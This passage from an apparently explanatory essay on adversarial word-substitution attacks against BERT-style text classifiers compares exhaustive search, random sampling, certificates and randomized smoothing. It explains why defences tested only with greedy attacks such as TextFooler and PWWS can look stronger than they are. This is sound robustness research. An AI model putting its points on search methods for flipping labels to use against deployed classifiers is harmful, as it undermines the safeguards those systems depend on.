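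Exhaustive checks soon become impractical. For long film reviews, proving that no combination of up to three edits worked took an average of 6,448 seconds per text, or nearly two hours. For short reviews with up to four edits, ruling out every combination took 46 seconds on average, while finding a successful one took 257. For any given text, ruling out every combination should take longer than finding one that works, so the resistant reviews probably had far fewer permitted versions, and some were safe mainly because their words have few substitutes.

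Random sampling is cheaper but answers a different question. Yang and colleagues estimated the share of permitted versions that keep the correct label by testing N random ones. By a standard inequality, the estimate is within ε of the true share with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

N > ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.025 and δ = 0.005, this requires 4,794 samples, and they used 5,000. For about 91% of long film reviews, BERT correctly classified more than 90% of the permitted versions. Their attack had still succeeded on 89.9% of such reviews. Most texts therefore have combinations of word changes that cause misclassification, but these combinations make up a small share of the permitted versions.

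Sampling therefore can't show that a text is safe. If all 5,000 random versions kept the label, up to 0.06% of the permitted versions could still flip it, at 95% confidence. For the review with 20 words and ten substitutes each, that is about 4 × 10^17 texts.

### Bounds that cover every combination

A certificate is a proof that no permitted combination of edits flips the label. It covers all the combinations at once, so there is no need to enumerate them. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), which fixes the permitted substitutes in advance, produces certificates with interval bound propagation. This method replaces each number in the network with the range of values it could take under any permitted edits, and carries these ranges forward layer by layer.

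The earlier threshold example, with a margin of 2 − 3 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), shows how interval propagation handles edits that have no effect alone. Both x values start between 0 and 1, so the input to ReLU is between −1 and 1, its output is between 0 and 1, and the margin is between −1 and 2. Because the lower bound is negative, the method does not certify the text, and it reaches this result without having to find the pair of edits.

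Interval propagation can also fail to certify a text that is safe. Suppose that one edit raises two hidden values, h₁ and h₂, from 0 to 1 together, and that the margin is 2 + 3h₁ − 3h₂. The margin is always 2, but interval propagation bounds each value separately, so it includes the impossible case of h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 1 and gives a lower bound of −1. Yang and colleagues mention a related weakness in some methods that prove safety for a whole region of the space in which the network represents words. The points in that region that would fool the classifier may not correspond to any real word.

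Randomized smoothing uses voting to obtain a robustness guarantee. In one version, the defender classifies many copies of the text, each with most of its words hidden at random, and takes the most frequent label. Suppose each vote uses two words from a 20-word text and the attacker changes two words. The chance that a vote uses neither changed word is (18 × 17) / (20 × 19), or about 80.5%, so the attacker can influence at most about 19.5% of the votes. If the correct class had 95% of the votes before the attack, it still has at least 75% afterwards, and the prediction doesn't change.

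This guarantee holds for any two edits, whatever they do alone or together. But a classifier that sees only two words at a time will make many mistakes on ordinary texts. If each vote used ten words instead, the attacker could influence 76% of the votes and the guarantee would disappear. The defender also has to estimate the vote shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. It applies to the voting system, not to the original classifier.

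Attacks and certificates approach the truth from opposite sides:

certified accuracy ≤ true accuracy under the best possible attack ≤ accuracy under a given attack

Suppose a classifier labels 100 texts correctly, an attack flips 40 of them, and certificates prove 35 others safe. The true number of safe texts is then between 35 and 60. For the remaining 25, the attack may have missed a combination, or the certification method may have failed to prove a safe text safe. A better search can settle some of these cases by finding a flip, but only a proof can show that a text is safe. Checking every combination gives the exact number. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, 32.5% of the short film reviews withstood every combination of up to four edits.

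Certificates also have drawbacks. In a test reported in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, training on such bounds alone lowered ordinary accuracy to 58.8%, compared with 73.6% and 70.2% for two methods that combined bounds with examples from a search. Most certificates also assume that the defender knows which substitutes the attacker will use, so a proof that covers every combination from one thesaurus gives no protection against a word from another. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) call this assumption unrealistic. Among the methods they examined, they found only one that did not need it, a smoothing method called RanMASK.

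### Defences tested only with greedy attacks

Researchers usually test defences without certificates against greedy attacks. Li and colleagues compared eleven defences using TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and TextBugger, which all edit words in ranked order. They had also tried genetic and particle-swarm search, but found both slow and ineffective within their query limit. They considered unlimited queries unfair to defenders, since almost no classifier could withstand such attacks.

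Their query limit was the number of words multiplied by the maximum number of substitutes per word, which was 50. A 44-word news item therefore gets 2,200 queries, which is also the number of possible single edits if every word has 50 substitutes. In that case, plain greedy search would use every query to choose its first edit, and a beam search that compares all edits would never reach its second step. The limit makes sense as a model of an attacker with few queries, but it rules out the searches that could test whether a defence withstands edits with no immediate benefit.

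In this benchmark, adding attacked texts to the training data raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 19.1% to 38.6% on news. It is unknown how much of this gain would remain under a wider search, because a defence can stop a greedy attack by removing the effect of the first edit. If the defended classifier no longer responds to A alone, an attack that accepts only improvements stops at once, even if B and C together would still flip the label.

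Training has the same blind spot as testing. A greedy attack that discards neutral and adverse edits produces no training examples that contain them, so the classifier gets little practice with combinations like B and C. Liu and colleagues provide a small test of how well such training carries over to another search. They retrained a film-review classifier on texts from the greedy attack PWWS or from their own local search, and then attacked it with both:

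| Attack | Before retraining | After training on greedy texts | After training on local-search texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (PWWS) | 82.8% | 75.4% | 74.2% |
| Local search | 85.6% | 80.2% | 78.2% |

Training the classifier on texts from the greedy attack, PWWS, lowered that attack's success rate by 7.4 points but lowered local search's by only 5.5. The gap between the two attacks grew from 2.8 points to 4.7, so someone who tested the retrained classifier only with PWWS would have overestimated the improvement. Training on texts from local search gave better protection against both attacks. Local search rarely keeps an edit with no immediate benefit, so even the classifier trained on its texts had probably seen few combinations like B and C.
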